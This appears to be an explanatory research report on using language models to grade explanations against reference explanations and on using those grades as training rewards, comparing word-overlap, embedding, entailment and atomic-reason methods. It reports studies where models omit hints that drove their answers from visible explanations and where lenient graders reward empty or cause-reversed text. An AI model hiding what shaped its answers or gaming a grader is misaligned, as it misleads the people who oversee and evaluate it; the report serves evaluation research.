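# How reliable are language models at grading whether an explanation matches a reference?

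## What does it mean to grade an explanation against a reference, and why train on the grade?

People who use language models often want the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. Checking those reasons by hand is slow, so developers give the job to a second language model, the grader. It reads a question, a reference explanation (usually written by a human expert) and the candidate explanation being tested. It then returns a verdict or a score for whether the candidate gives the same reasons as the reference. Some developers use these grades only to compare models. Others use them as a reward in training, which makes the model that writes the candidates (the policy) more likely to write whatever the grader accepts.

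An ordinary reward model computes a score R(q, r) from a question q and a response r. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the reference-based kind as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the "ground truth" that the response has to agree with. Its tests cover short answers (numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice letters, short strings) and leave out questions that call for a proof or an open-ended reply. The same notation works for explanations, but explanations are harder to grade, because two of them can give the same reason in almost entirely different words, or share nearly every word and contradict each other.

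In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Tutors had written a stepwise explanation for each question, and the model earned reward when its own explanation resembled the tutor's, with separate rewards for the right answer and the right format. A small text-encoding model scored the resemblance, because the team considered a full language-model grader slow, expensive and prone to biases such as favouring long answers. They also avoided counting shared keywords, because that teaches a model to memorise terms.

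### One reference, four candidates

Take the question "Which month is colder in Oslo, January or July?" and this reference explanation: "January. The noon sun stands lower then, so its light spreads over more ground, and the ground and the air above it warm up less."

| Candidate | Text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "It is January. Midday sunlight comes in at a shallower angle, the same beam has to cover a larger area, and land and air get less heat from it." |
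| Reversal | "January. The ground and the air above it warm up less then, so the noon sun stands lower and its light spreads over more ground." |
| Other reason | "January. The days are far shorter then, so the ground has little time to warm up and a long night in which to cool." |
| Empty text | "January. A well-understood set of seasonal factors comes together at northern latitudes, and these factors fully account for the difference." |

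Only the paraphrase matches the reference. The reversal reuses almost all of the reference's wording but swaps cause and effect, so it claims that cold weather keeps the sun low. The other reason is true but has nothing to do with the angle of the light. The empty text sounds like an explanation but doesn't explain anything.

Entailment makes this slightly more exact. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true, and two texts are equivalent when each entails the other, as with a good paraphrase. Entailment in one direction is not enough. Someone who accepts the reference would probably accept the empty text too, since the sun's height is a seasonal factor, but nobody could infer the sun's height from the empty text. The other reason is a more awkward case because an astronomer could derive both the low sun and the short days from the tilt of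 the Earth's axis. But neither explanation mentions the tilt, and an ordinary reader of one would not infer the other.

### Match, correctness and faithfulness

A candidate matches the reference if it gives the same reasons, whatever the wording. A matching explanation can still be wrong if the reference is wrong. Suppose the expert had written that January is colder because the Earth is farther from the sun. Many people believe this, but the Earth is closest to the sun in early January. A candidate that repeated the mistake would match, and the paraphrase in the table, which is correct, would not. A correct explanation can also fail to match a correct reference, as the other reason in the table does.

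An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and point out that an explanation can have either without the other. If the prompt had included the remark "my teacher says January", and the policy had simply followed it and then written the paraphrase, the explanation would match the reference and be correct but unfaithful. If the policy had instead reached January through the distance theory and said so, its explanation would be faithful but wrong, and would not match the good reference. A candidate's text alone doesn't show whether it is faithful, so the table has columns for match and correctness but not for faithfulness.

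The remark about the teacher resembles the hints that researchers use in experiments. They add a hint towards some answer to a question and check whether the model acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that hints came up in 87.5% of the "thinking" that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers that users would see. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports figures of 93.0% and zero. Such rates depend on how the outputs are classified. Two methods applied to the same outputs in *Lie to Me* gave overall faithfulness of 69.7% and 82.6%, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Even so, the gap between thinking and answers makes a matching grade less likely to catch unfaithful explanations, since a grader usually reads the visible explanation,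 where the hints are often left out.

Training on the match doesn't obviously help with faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems that learn to write explanations from human-written ones, and conclude that plausibility dominates in these systems, with no guarantee of faithfulness. The same should hold when the human text enters through a reward, because the reward depends only on the reference and the candidate, not on what happened inside the policy. Even careful researchers mix up the two terms. Pappone and colleagues report gains in "explanation faithfulness", but they measured which explanations other language models preferred for soundness, clarity, completeness and focus.

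*CoRA* (2026) trains on a related question, whether an explanation supports the answer the model gave, right or wrong. It hides the correct answer from its grader, so a well-argued case for a wrong answer, such as July, could score highly.

### From a grade to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces outputs, something scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the only feedback used in training, so the policy is never given examples of better outputs.

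Much of the work on explanations uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model being trained generates a group of outputs. The algorithm gives each output an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that an output with a below-average reward gets a negative advantage, and the update makes that output less likely. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) notes that GRPO can also learn from graded scores, not just all-or-nothing rewards, which suits open-ended text.

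Suppose the policy writes six explanations for the Oslo question, the group size that Pappone and colleagues used, and only the paraphrase matches. If the grader accepts only the paraphrase, the paraphrase gets an advantage of about +2.24 and the other five get about −0.45 each. If the grader also wrongly accepts the empty text, both accepted explanations get about +1.41 and the remaining four get about −0.71 each. Training then reinforces the empty text as strongly as the paraphrase, and reinforces the paraphrase less than before. If the short-days explanation is among the other four, training makes it rarer, although it is true.

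A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of matching candidates that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-matching candidates that it accepts. The share of rewarded explanations that match the reference depends on both rates and on how often the policy writes a matching explanation. If 20 out of 100 candidates match, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% accepts 18 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80, so nearly a third of the explanations that earn reward don't match the reference.

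What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward checks, makes this point about final answers. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive. Similarly, a grader that rejects the short-days explanation judges the match correctly, but it still makes an error if the designer wanted true explanations and used the match as a stand-in.

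### Right answers, wrong reasons

All four candidates name the right month, so a reward that checks only the month gives them equal scores. Every advantage in such a group is then zero, and training can't favor the paraphrase over the empty text, which is the basic reason to grade the explanation.

Where a program can check final answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers have done very well without grading explanations against a reference. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) credits rewards based on these checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning. For proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers, developers rely on learned rewards, which the paper calls fragile. A reference explanation at least gives a grader something fixed to compare with.

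The case for training on the grade is stronger when there are only two possible answers, because a policy that guesses is right half the time whatever reasons it gives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, study this in generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses to a prompt, write a critique of them and then name the better one. The model's critique is the explanation being graded, and a human annotator's critique is the reference. In one of their examples, a model prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and says that both are factually correct. The human had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

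On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, they found flawed critiques behind 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. These are percentages of right verdicts only, since the paper's introduction counts flawed critiques among correct predictions and a later section writes the quantity as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), though the passage that reports the figures uses only the phrase "this probability". Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on HelpSteer3 in the same paper is 82%, so roughly 21% of all its verdicts were right but had flawed critiques. For the small model, at 65% accuracy, the figure is about 29%.

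Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the human one and counted it as "flawed" if the two overlapped too little. Nobody checked individually whether the critiques were sound. The numbers therefore come from the same kind of matching grader this report is evaluating. It agreed with hand labels on about nine in ten of 49 test critiques, and one of the three models whose critiques it graded was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. A critique that made a different but valid point, like the one about short days in Oslo, could be counted as flawed.

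*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. It defines the same conditional share as the number of right verdicts whose reasons fail the match, divided by all right verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, it reports 12.4%, less than half of the other estimate. The team used a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, and a different reference, which Gemini 3 Pro had composed from several annotators' comments. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was 5.6%, the lowest of any model on that dataset, which is not very surprising because it both wrote the references and graded the reasons against them. Lai and colleagues concede that a preference can have several valid justifications, but argue that the reasons must be fairly objective because strong models converge on the reference. Since a strong model wrote the references, that convergence could equally reflect habits that strong models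 share.

So the absolute size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of about two. The differences between models look more reliable. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40.0%. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same small policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's scores on outside benchmarks kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. Accuracy alone would not have predicted this result, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and other differences between them could have contributed.

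Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, examine the gap by splitting human critiques into atomic reasons, single claims that a grader can match separately, and counting how many a model recovers. In one example, the prompt asks for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same response as the human expert. The expert gave four reasons, including that the losing response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. By the paper's count, o3 gave three of the four and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised the emojis and noted that the winner's heading said "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether that was true. On average, even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This test is harsher than checking whether a critique is flawed, because a sound critique can still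 omit reasons that a human listed.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is limited to two-way choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that it largely is, because a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, they found almost no right answers with invalid solutions. But *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, an average of 55.4% of right answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, came with reasoning that scored below the study's cut-off for soundness. The two results may not conflict, since a long solution has many steps where a slip could leave the final number unchanged, and a strict cut-off will count those slips. Still, a large answer space doesn't seem to guarantee sound reasoning,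 at least in small models.

Rewarding only the verdict can also make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B that way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. To address this, they rewarded the model only when its verdict was correct and a grader found that its reasons matched the reference.

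## How is a match turned into a number?

Training needs a number for every explanation. Lai and colleagues used 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Other teams use fractions. The crudest methods count shared words, and the most careful ones split an explanation into single claims and pair each claim with one in the reference. Which of the four Oslo candidates scores highest depends on the method, and some methods score another candidate above the paraphrase.

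### Counting shared words

Researchers built ROUGE, a family of scores, to compare automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, in any order. ROUGE-L, which Pappone and colleagues tried as a rival reward, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the candidate. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

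The Oslo reference has 25 words and the paraphrase has 29. The longest sequence they share is "January, the, and, and, air, less", so recall is 6/25 = 0.24, precision is 6/29 = 0.21 and F1 is 0.22. The same count for all four candidates gives this ranking:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 (F1) | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Other reason | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase | 0.26 | 0.22 |
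| Empty text | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The reversal uses the same 25 words as the reference in a different order, so ROUGE-1 gives it a perfect score. ROUGE-L accounts for order but still ranks the reversal first. The paraphrase, the only candidate that matches the reference, ranks third. If these four candidates formed a GRPO group, the paraphrase's ROUGE-L score would be below the average of 0.29, so training would make it rarer.

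Scoring by word overlap assumes that people who give the same reason use the same words. That's a bad assumption for explanations, though it may be close to true for a chemical formula or a date.

### One vector for the whole explanation

Pappone and colleagues wanted to compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the directions are:

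cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team's embedding model had 600 million parameters and needed only one pass over each text.

The raw cosine didn't separate good explanations from bad ones well enough. Explanations of exam questions resemble each other in style and subject, so the cosine between any two of them tends to be high. The team therefore embedded a random sample from its dataset, averaged the vectors, and subtracted each candidate's similarity to that average:

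reward = 4 × [cos(candidate, tutor's explanation) − cos(candidate, average explanation)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specific explanation has a cosine of 0.88 with the tutor's text and 0.68 with the average, while a generic one has 0.74 and 0.71. Their rewards are 0.80 and 0.12, which are much further apart than their raw cosines with the tutor's text. Subtracting the same number from every candidate would have no effect, because GRPO removes the group's average anyway. Subtracting the cosine with the average helps because it is larger for candidates that sound like explanations in general.

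The factor of 4 instead makes differences in similarity large enough to affect the total reward. The team adds this similarity to the rewards for the answer, the format and a non-empty block of thinking. A right answer is worth 1, so a similarity that varied by only a few hundredths would hardly count. Multiplying by 4 spreads it over a range of roughly 0 to 1, although the team concedes that an unweighted sum can still let some parts count for more than others.

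Under this formula, a policy could in principle score higher than a word-for-word copy of the tutor's explanation. If that explanation has a similarity of 0.8 to the average, a copy scores 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8, but the maximum is about 2.5. The maximum goes to a vector that points in the direction from the average to the tutor's text and so exaggerates whatever is distinctive about that text. It's unclear whether any readable text has such a vector, and Pappone and colleagues report that their rewards covered the range from 0 to 1 well.

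On the Oslo question, an embedding model should place the paraphrase much closer to the reference than ROUGE does, and the subtraction should lower the empty text's score considerably. The reversal is the difficult case because it has the same topic and words as the reference, and the only real difference is what causes what. One vector has to summarise all of this, and nothing in the formula checks the direction of a cause. The method assumes that distance between vectors reflects a difference in reasons and not just in subject matter, which is a strong assumption when every candidate answers the same question.

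### Entailment in both directions

Unlike word counts and vectors, natural language inference (NLI) tests whether one text follows from another. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To test for a match, a developer runs the model twice, once with the reference as the premise and once with the candidate as the premise, and accepts the candidate only if both labels are "entailment". For a score between 0 and 1, the developer can take the smaller of the two entailment probabilities.

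An accurate NLI model would accept only the paraphrase among the Oslo candidates in both directions. Testing only whether the reference entails the candidate would also accept the empty text, and a candidate that makes fewer claims passes this test more easily. A less accurate model might also accept the reversal, since each separate fact in it appears in the reference.

The weakness of the two-way test is that it gives no partial credit. A candidate that explained both the angle of the sun and the short days would entail the reference, but the reference would not entail it, so the candidate would fail for including an extra true reason. A candidate that gave nine of an expert's ten reasons would also fail. A candidate can pass only if both texts have exactly the same content, which is realistic for single sentences but rare for explanations several paragraphs long.

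### One verdict for the whole explanation

A language model can apply a looser standard if a developer describes one. Lai and colleagues give their grader the original prompt, the two responses being compared, the reference explanation and the candidate explanation. The grader first picks out the deciding facts in the reference, such as a factual error or a safety problem, and ignores the boilerplate. It then checks whether the candidate explicitly includes those facts, and returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match. If the reference is about a calculation error and the candidate is about a style problem, the grader should return 0.

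This is close to testing whether the candidate entails the core of the reference. Extra reasons don't count against the candidate, so an explanation that gave both the sun's angle and the short days would pass. A grader that followed the instructions would accept the Oslo paraphrase and reject the other three.

Over a whole benchmark, the team combines these verdicts with accuracy into a "fidelity score", the share of all cases in which a model picks the right response and also gives matching reasons. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, this comes to 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%. (The paper abbreviates this to "F-Score", but it has nothing to do with F1.)

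A single verdict is simple and needs only one call to the grader, but it depends on what the grader treats as the core of the reference, which the verdict doesn't show. If a reference has four decisive reasons and the candidate names three, the candidate gets 1 or 0 depending on how strict the grader is, and the number doesn't show which reason was missing. The method assumes that every reference has a core and that different readers would find the same one.

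### Splitting explanations into atomic reasons

Atomic matching makes those decisions visible. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their version MetaJudge. They had GPT-5 rewrite the human comments on each pair of responses in HelpSteer3 as a list of separate points.

GPT-5 had to make each point specific and base it on the comments, with numbers or examples where possible. It also had to merge duplicates, drop vague or neutral remarks, skip remarks that conflicted with each other, and add nothing of its own. The team kept only cases with three to seven points, which left 1,000 cases averaging 4.37 points each. They checked 93 by hand and judged the lists faithful to the original comments.

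In one case, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a man called "Geoffrey Hurd". Three annotators commented on two replies, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three faults in the losing reply. That reply suggested without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, a real minister, had called himself "mesmerized" by Thatcher, didn't directly reject the user's claim, and digressed into the difference between metaphor and literal speech. GPT-5 left out the remark that the other reply was "less subjective", as well as some praise that conflicted with another annotator's comment. The resulting list is narrower than the annotators' comments. It consists mostly of complaints, and a model's explanation gets no credit for matching their praise.

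The model under test must list its reasons, most important first, before it gives a verdict. When the team compares models, each must give the same number of reasons (five, for example), so that none can gain by writing more.

A grader then goes through the reference list and finds the closest reason in the model's list for each item. It scores the pair from 0 to 1:

| Score | When the grader should give it |
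|---|---|
| 0 | The reason is missing, contradicts the reference, or is too vague to locate the problem |
| 0.25 | It mentions part of the point and goes no further |
| 0.5 | It addresses the point but leaves out several key steps |
| 0.75 | It makes the main point but lacks minor details or conditions |
| 1 | It makes the whole point, with the evidence and conditions |

The team tells the grader to lean towards low scores. In one comparison of two stories, a human objected that one story confusingly gave a dragon the same name as an established character, Hinata Hyuga. Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanation mentioned a "Hinata dragon" but not the problem with it, and got 0.25 for that reason. It missed the human's other two reasons, so its total was 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%.

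#### One partner each

Wang, Liu and colleagues allow each reason in the reference or the candidate to match at most one reason in the other, because otherwise a model could score well with a single broad reason. If a reference has four reasons and the candidate says only "the other response follows the instructions better", a lenient grader might accept this as a version of all four, giving the candidate 4/4 = 1.0. Under the rule, the vague reason can count only once, for 1/4 = 0.25. The scoring scale should already have given it 0 for vagueness, so the rule matters mostly when a grader doesn't apply the scale properly.

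Among all the pairings that obey the rule, the method uses the one with the highest total:

S_total = max over pairings π of the sum of s_ij for all pairs (i, j) in π

s_ij is the score for reference reason i and candidate reason j. Matching the highest-scoring pair first doesn't always give the highest total. Suppose candidate reason A scores 1.0 with reference reason 1 and 0.75 with reference reason 2, while candidate reason B scores 0.75 with reference reason 1 and 0 with reference reason 2. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.5.

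This formula needs a score for every possible pair of reasons, but with the published prompt, the model returns only the best partner for each reference reason. If two reference reasons have the same best partner, the rule can cancel one of the matches, but there is no second-best score to replace it. The result may be slightly too low for candidates whose reasons overlap.

The recall for one case is S_total divided by the number of reference reasons. The paper calls the average recall over all cases "rationale consistency".

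For the Tips advertisements, o3 had a recall of 0.75 and o3-mini a recall of 0, although they gave the same verdict. Besides the missing product name and the broken limit, the expert objected to the losing response's hashtags and to the winning response for leaving out the idea of playing "in advance". Of these four points, o3 missed only the hashtags. It got credit for the point against the winner because it mentioned the missing wording and ranked name and length as more important. A more lenient grader might have given o3-mini 0.25 for noting that the winner's heading mentioned the limit. That would have raised its recall only to 0.06, so the gap doesn't depend on the grader's strictness.

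Two of the expert's four reasons largely overlap, although the method treats all four as independent. The prompt said only "count limit 100", which the expert took to mean characters. The losing advertisements exceed 100 characters only because of their hashtags, so two of the reasons rest on largely the same fact. A model that read the limit as 100 words would have had a good reason to disagree with the expert, but would still have lost a quarter of the available score.

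#### Reasons that depend on each other

The steps of an explanation usually depend on each other, unlike complaints about an advertisement, which can mostly stand alone. The obvious way to split the Oslo reference is into three facts: the noon sun stands lower in January, its light spreads over more ground, and the ground and air warm up less. The reversal contains all three, so atomic matching would give it a recall of 1.0, the same as the paraphrase. The reversal gets only the causal links wrong, and splitting the text removed those links along with the word "so".

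The remedy is to include the causal links in the atomic reasons, as in "because the sun is lower, its light spreads over more ground" and "because the light is spread out, the ground and air warm up less". This makes both decomposition and grading harder. The grader must infer the links from the paraphrase, which doesn't state them. MetaJudge's evidence comes from lists of complaints, so its success there doesn't show that atomic matching works on explanations whose point is the order of cause and effect.

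### From matched reasons to a score

Besides recall, the matches can be summarised by precision, F1 or average precision. Precision is the share of the candidate's reasons that match, and F1 combines it with recall as before. Average precision also rewards listing matching reasons earlier. Suppose a reference has four reasons and a candidate lists five, of which the first, third and fourth each fully match a different reference reason. At each match, average precision takes the share of reasons up to that point that match (here 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4). It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of reference reasons, giving about 0.60.

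| Score | Computation | Result | After adding 20 irrelevant reasons at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 3/5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the same three matches had come in places 3, 4 and 5, average precision would have dropped to 0.36, and the other scores would have stayed the same.

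Wang, Liu and colleagues use recall to compare models and average precision to train them. They chose average precision because it encourages a model to put its most important reasons at the top. But as the last column shows, it doesn't penalize a model for adding reasons after its last match, and one of them might be another match. A fixed length prevents this in their comparisons but doesn't apply in training. Their formula also counts every pair in the final matching as a full match, even if the grader scored it at only 0.25.

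Wang, Wang and colleagues chose F1 for training after finding that recall encouraged very long lists. In a single output, their grader counts the "key arguments" in the human critique and the model's critique, matches them and calculates F1. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice on its own. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response, and the grader can use each of the model's arguments only once. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of arguments in both critiques. If the model's critique repeats a point several times, the score is 0.

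The team then turns the F1 score back into a yes-or-no reward, which is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The candidate with three matches out of five scores 0.67 and passes. A candidate that gives four reasons and matches two of the reference's four scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

Combined with another rule, this cut-off can penalize a model for making additional true points. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts as a reference argument. A model that names the fatal error and one other key argument scores 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67 and passes. If it names the fatal error and two other arguments, it scores 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 and receives no credit, even if all three points are true.

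#### Separating silence from error

F1 treats a reason the candidate left out the same as one it got wrong, but *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its grader reads the candidate as ordinary prose, next to a list of one to five key points, and gives each point one of three labels. A point is a match if the candidate covers all of its essential parts correctly. It is missing if the candidate omits it, covers only part of it, stays vague or gives a different reason. It is incorrect if the candidate addresses the point but contradicts an essential part, such as a number, conclusion or causal relation.

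With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the team defines precision as m/(m + e) and recall as m/(m + u + e). Their F1, which they call Keypoint-F1, is therefore:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one. A candidate that matches three of four points and omits the last scores 6/7 = 0.86. If it gets the last point wrong, it scores 6/8 = 0.75. So a candidate that has matched at least one point scores higher by omitting another than by getting it wrong. With no matches, the score is 0 either way.

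"Precision" here, unlike in ordinary F1, covers only what the candidate says about the listed points. The 20 irrelevant reasons would therefore leave the score unchanged, and so would 20 false ones, as long as they didn't contradict a key point.

The labels for wrong causal relations apply to the Oslo reversal. Suppose the key points are that the noon sun is lower in January, that its light therefore spreads over more ground, and that the ground and air therefore warm up less. The paraphrase matches all three and gets 1.0. The reversal matches the point about the sun's height. It mentions the spread of the light without saying that the low sun causes it, so that point counts as missing, and it contradicts the point about warming. Its score is 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The empty text and the short-days explanation both get 0. So even though the grader has applied every label correctly, the short-days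 explanation, which is true, scores lower than one that has cause and effect backwards.

For most of the training examples in *EnGRICH*, the reference key points are a model's prediction of what a human would have said. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 examples had human critiques. Li and colleagues trained a model on those to write key points for any pair of responses, and used it to supply the points for the other 48,000.

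#### Combining the reasons with the verdict

All four teams that grade critiques withhold credit for the reasons if the verdict is wrong, but they score a right verdict with bad reasons differently. Lai and colleagues give it 0, the same as a wrong verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the score for the verdict by average precision, so a right verdict with no matching reason also gets 0. The other two teams give 1 for a right verdict plus a weight λ times the score for the reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons always earns more than a wrong verdict.

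The difference matters most when the grader makes mistakes. With multiplication, a grader that misses a match reduces the reward for a correct verdict to zero. The same mistake loses only the bonus when the match score is added instead, but a lucky guess still earns 1. The weight given to the reasons should therefore depend on how reliably they are graded.

### When the reference isn't the only good explanation

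Every method so far works only if the reference lists every reason worth giving. References rarely do, so even a perfect grader gives the short-days explanation no credit.

The scores differ in how they treat a good reason that the expert left out. Adding it to the expert's reasons doesn't affect recall, Keypoint-F1 or the yes-or-no verdict of Lai and colleagues, but it lowers F1 and makes two-way entailment fail. For example, if the reference has three reasons about the sun's angle and a candidate gives those three plus two about day length, its recall is 1.0 and its F1 is 0.75. If the candidate instead replaces the expert's reasons with the new one, it gets little credit from any score that compares reasons. ROUGE rates the short-days text above the paraphrase, but only because that text shares more words with the reference.

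One possible fix is to merge the reasons into a longer reference, as teams with several annotators already do with their comments. For Oslo, this would be reasonable if the aim is a complete explanation, since the low sun and the short days both contribute to the cold. The paraphrase would then get a recall of 3/5 = 0.6, which is fair if the answer should give both causes but harsh if a good short answer is enough. For a theorem with two different proofs, merging would be wrong, because an answer needs only one of them. A developer should instead keep the references separate, score the candidate against each and take the highest score. Someone therefore has to decide for each question whether the reasons are parts of one explanation or alternatives.

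Merging also makes long reference lists hard to match in full. If the reference has seven reasons and the model may give only five, its recall can't exceed 5/7, or 0.71, however good the five are. The best models' average recall of about 40% doesn't mean that 60% of their reasoning is bad, partly because of this limit and partly because recall doesn't measure the quality of their unmatched reasons, some of which may be better than the expert's.

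How teams build their data can hide the problem. For a second benchmark, on creative writing, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples, then removed those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. A single list of reasons probably suits those 207 much better than the 143 they removed. Two of the three datasets that Lai and colleagues used contained only the preferred response, without reasons, so they showed Gemini 3 Pro the right answer and had it write a justification to serve as the reference. This gives the grader one argument for the right answer, and the procedure includes no search for others.

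The argument that strong models tend to converge on the same reasons is more plausible for some questions than for others. Most careful readers will point to a calculation error if one response contains it, but when two stories differ in plot, pace and tone, they can prefer the same story for reasons that hardly overlap. A low score means much more in the first case, but the score alone doesn't show which case applies.

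## How often do graders agree with people?

Each of these scores depends on the grader's decisions about single explanations or single reasons, so one way to check the grader is to have people make the same decisions and compare. For explanations, such checks cover a few dozen to a few hundred items. There are larger studies of short answers and careful studies of mathematical proofs, but their tasks differ from matching explanations in ways that affect the agreement rates.

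### Forty-nine critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues drew 49 cases from HelpSteer3, each with a model's critique of two responses and a human's critique of the same pair. They labelled each model critique by hand as correct if it accurately identified problems in the responses and as flawed if it didn't. Three language models then tried to predict these labels. In one condition, the grader saw the two responses and the model's critique and judged directly whether the critique was right. In the others, it compared the model's critique with the human's, using either all arguments or only the key ones.

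| Grader | No human critique | All arguments, F1 | All arguments, recall | Key arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 42 (86%) | 46 (94%) | 45 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 (49%) | 38 (78%) | 40 (82%) | 42 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

All three graders did much better when given the human critique as a reference, but the sample was only 49 critiques. Gemini scored 92% with the reference (95% interval about 81% to 97%) and 73% without it (about 60% to 84%). These intervals overlap slightly, but both scores come from the same 49 critiques, which allows a more precise comparison. Gemini made 13 errors without the reference and 4 with it. In the least favourable case, the reference corrected all 13 and caused 4 new ones, and a split that uneven would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The reference therefore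 very probably helps, but the sample is too small to show whether it helps by 10 points or 30. It is even less clear which matching method is better, because for Gemini, recall over all arguments beat F1 over key arguments by only one critique.

The team picked GPT-5 mini with key arguments for training because it was cheaper. The grader behind their reward therefore agreed with people 86% of the time, with an interval from about 73% to 93%.

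GPT-4o mini's 27% is well below the roughly 50% it would get by guessing at random on these yes-or-no questions. A grader can only do that badly if it leans heavily towards the wrong answer. If 13 of the 49 critiques were correct and 36 were flawed, a grader that approved everything would get 13 right (27%), and one that rejected everything would get 36 right (73%). Those are exactly GPT-4o mini's scores without the reference and with key arguments. This may be a coincidence, but the accuracy figures don't rule out that the reference mostly changed the model's default answer.

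The labels also record whether a critique was correct, not whether it matched the human's. If a model made a valid point that the human had missed, a grader that correctly found no match would be marked wrong. Gemini's four errors may include cases like this, so its accuracy at matching could be higher than 92%. It could also be lower, if Gemini accepted some critiques that were correct but didn't match.

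### Checking single reasons

In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested matching directly. They asked models to explain cartoon captions and, for each caption, wrote one to three "elements" that any good explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The elements are that people call politicians weasels as an insult, and that the word also means the animal. GPT-4o judged whether each explanation contained each element.

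GPT-4o agreed with 92% of 300 human judgments. Averaged over the three models whose explanations it graded, it accepted 93.5% of explanations that had the element and 14.8% of those that lacked it. Because of these false positives, Narad and colleagues advise reading their benchmark's scores as upper bounds.

The false positive rate is much less certain than the accuracy, because most explanations did contain the element. If each of the three models supplied 100 judgments, the rates for GPT-4o's own explanations correspond to 4 wrong acceptances in 27 non-matching cases, or 14.8%, with an interval from about 6% to 32%. The rate was 10.0% for explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.6% for those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with so few cases the difference could easily be noise.

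The elements were also unusually easy to grade. The team had its grader judge sample explanations ten times each, then rewrote or deleted any element on which more than 30% of the verdicts disagreed. This cut the list from 655 elements to 499. An expert who writes an explanation for students doesn't test it this way, so a grader will probably make more errors on ordinary references.

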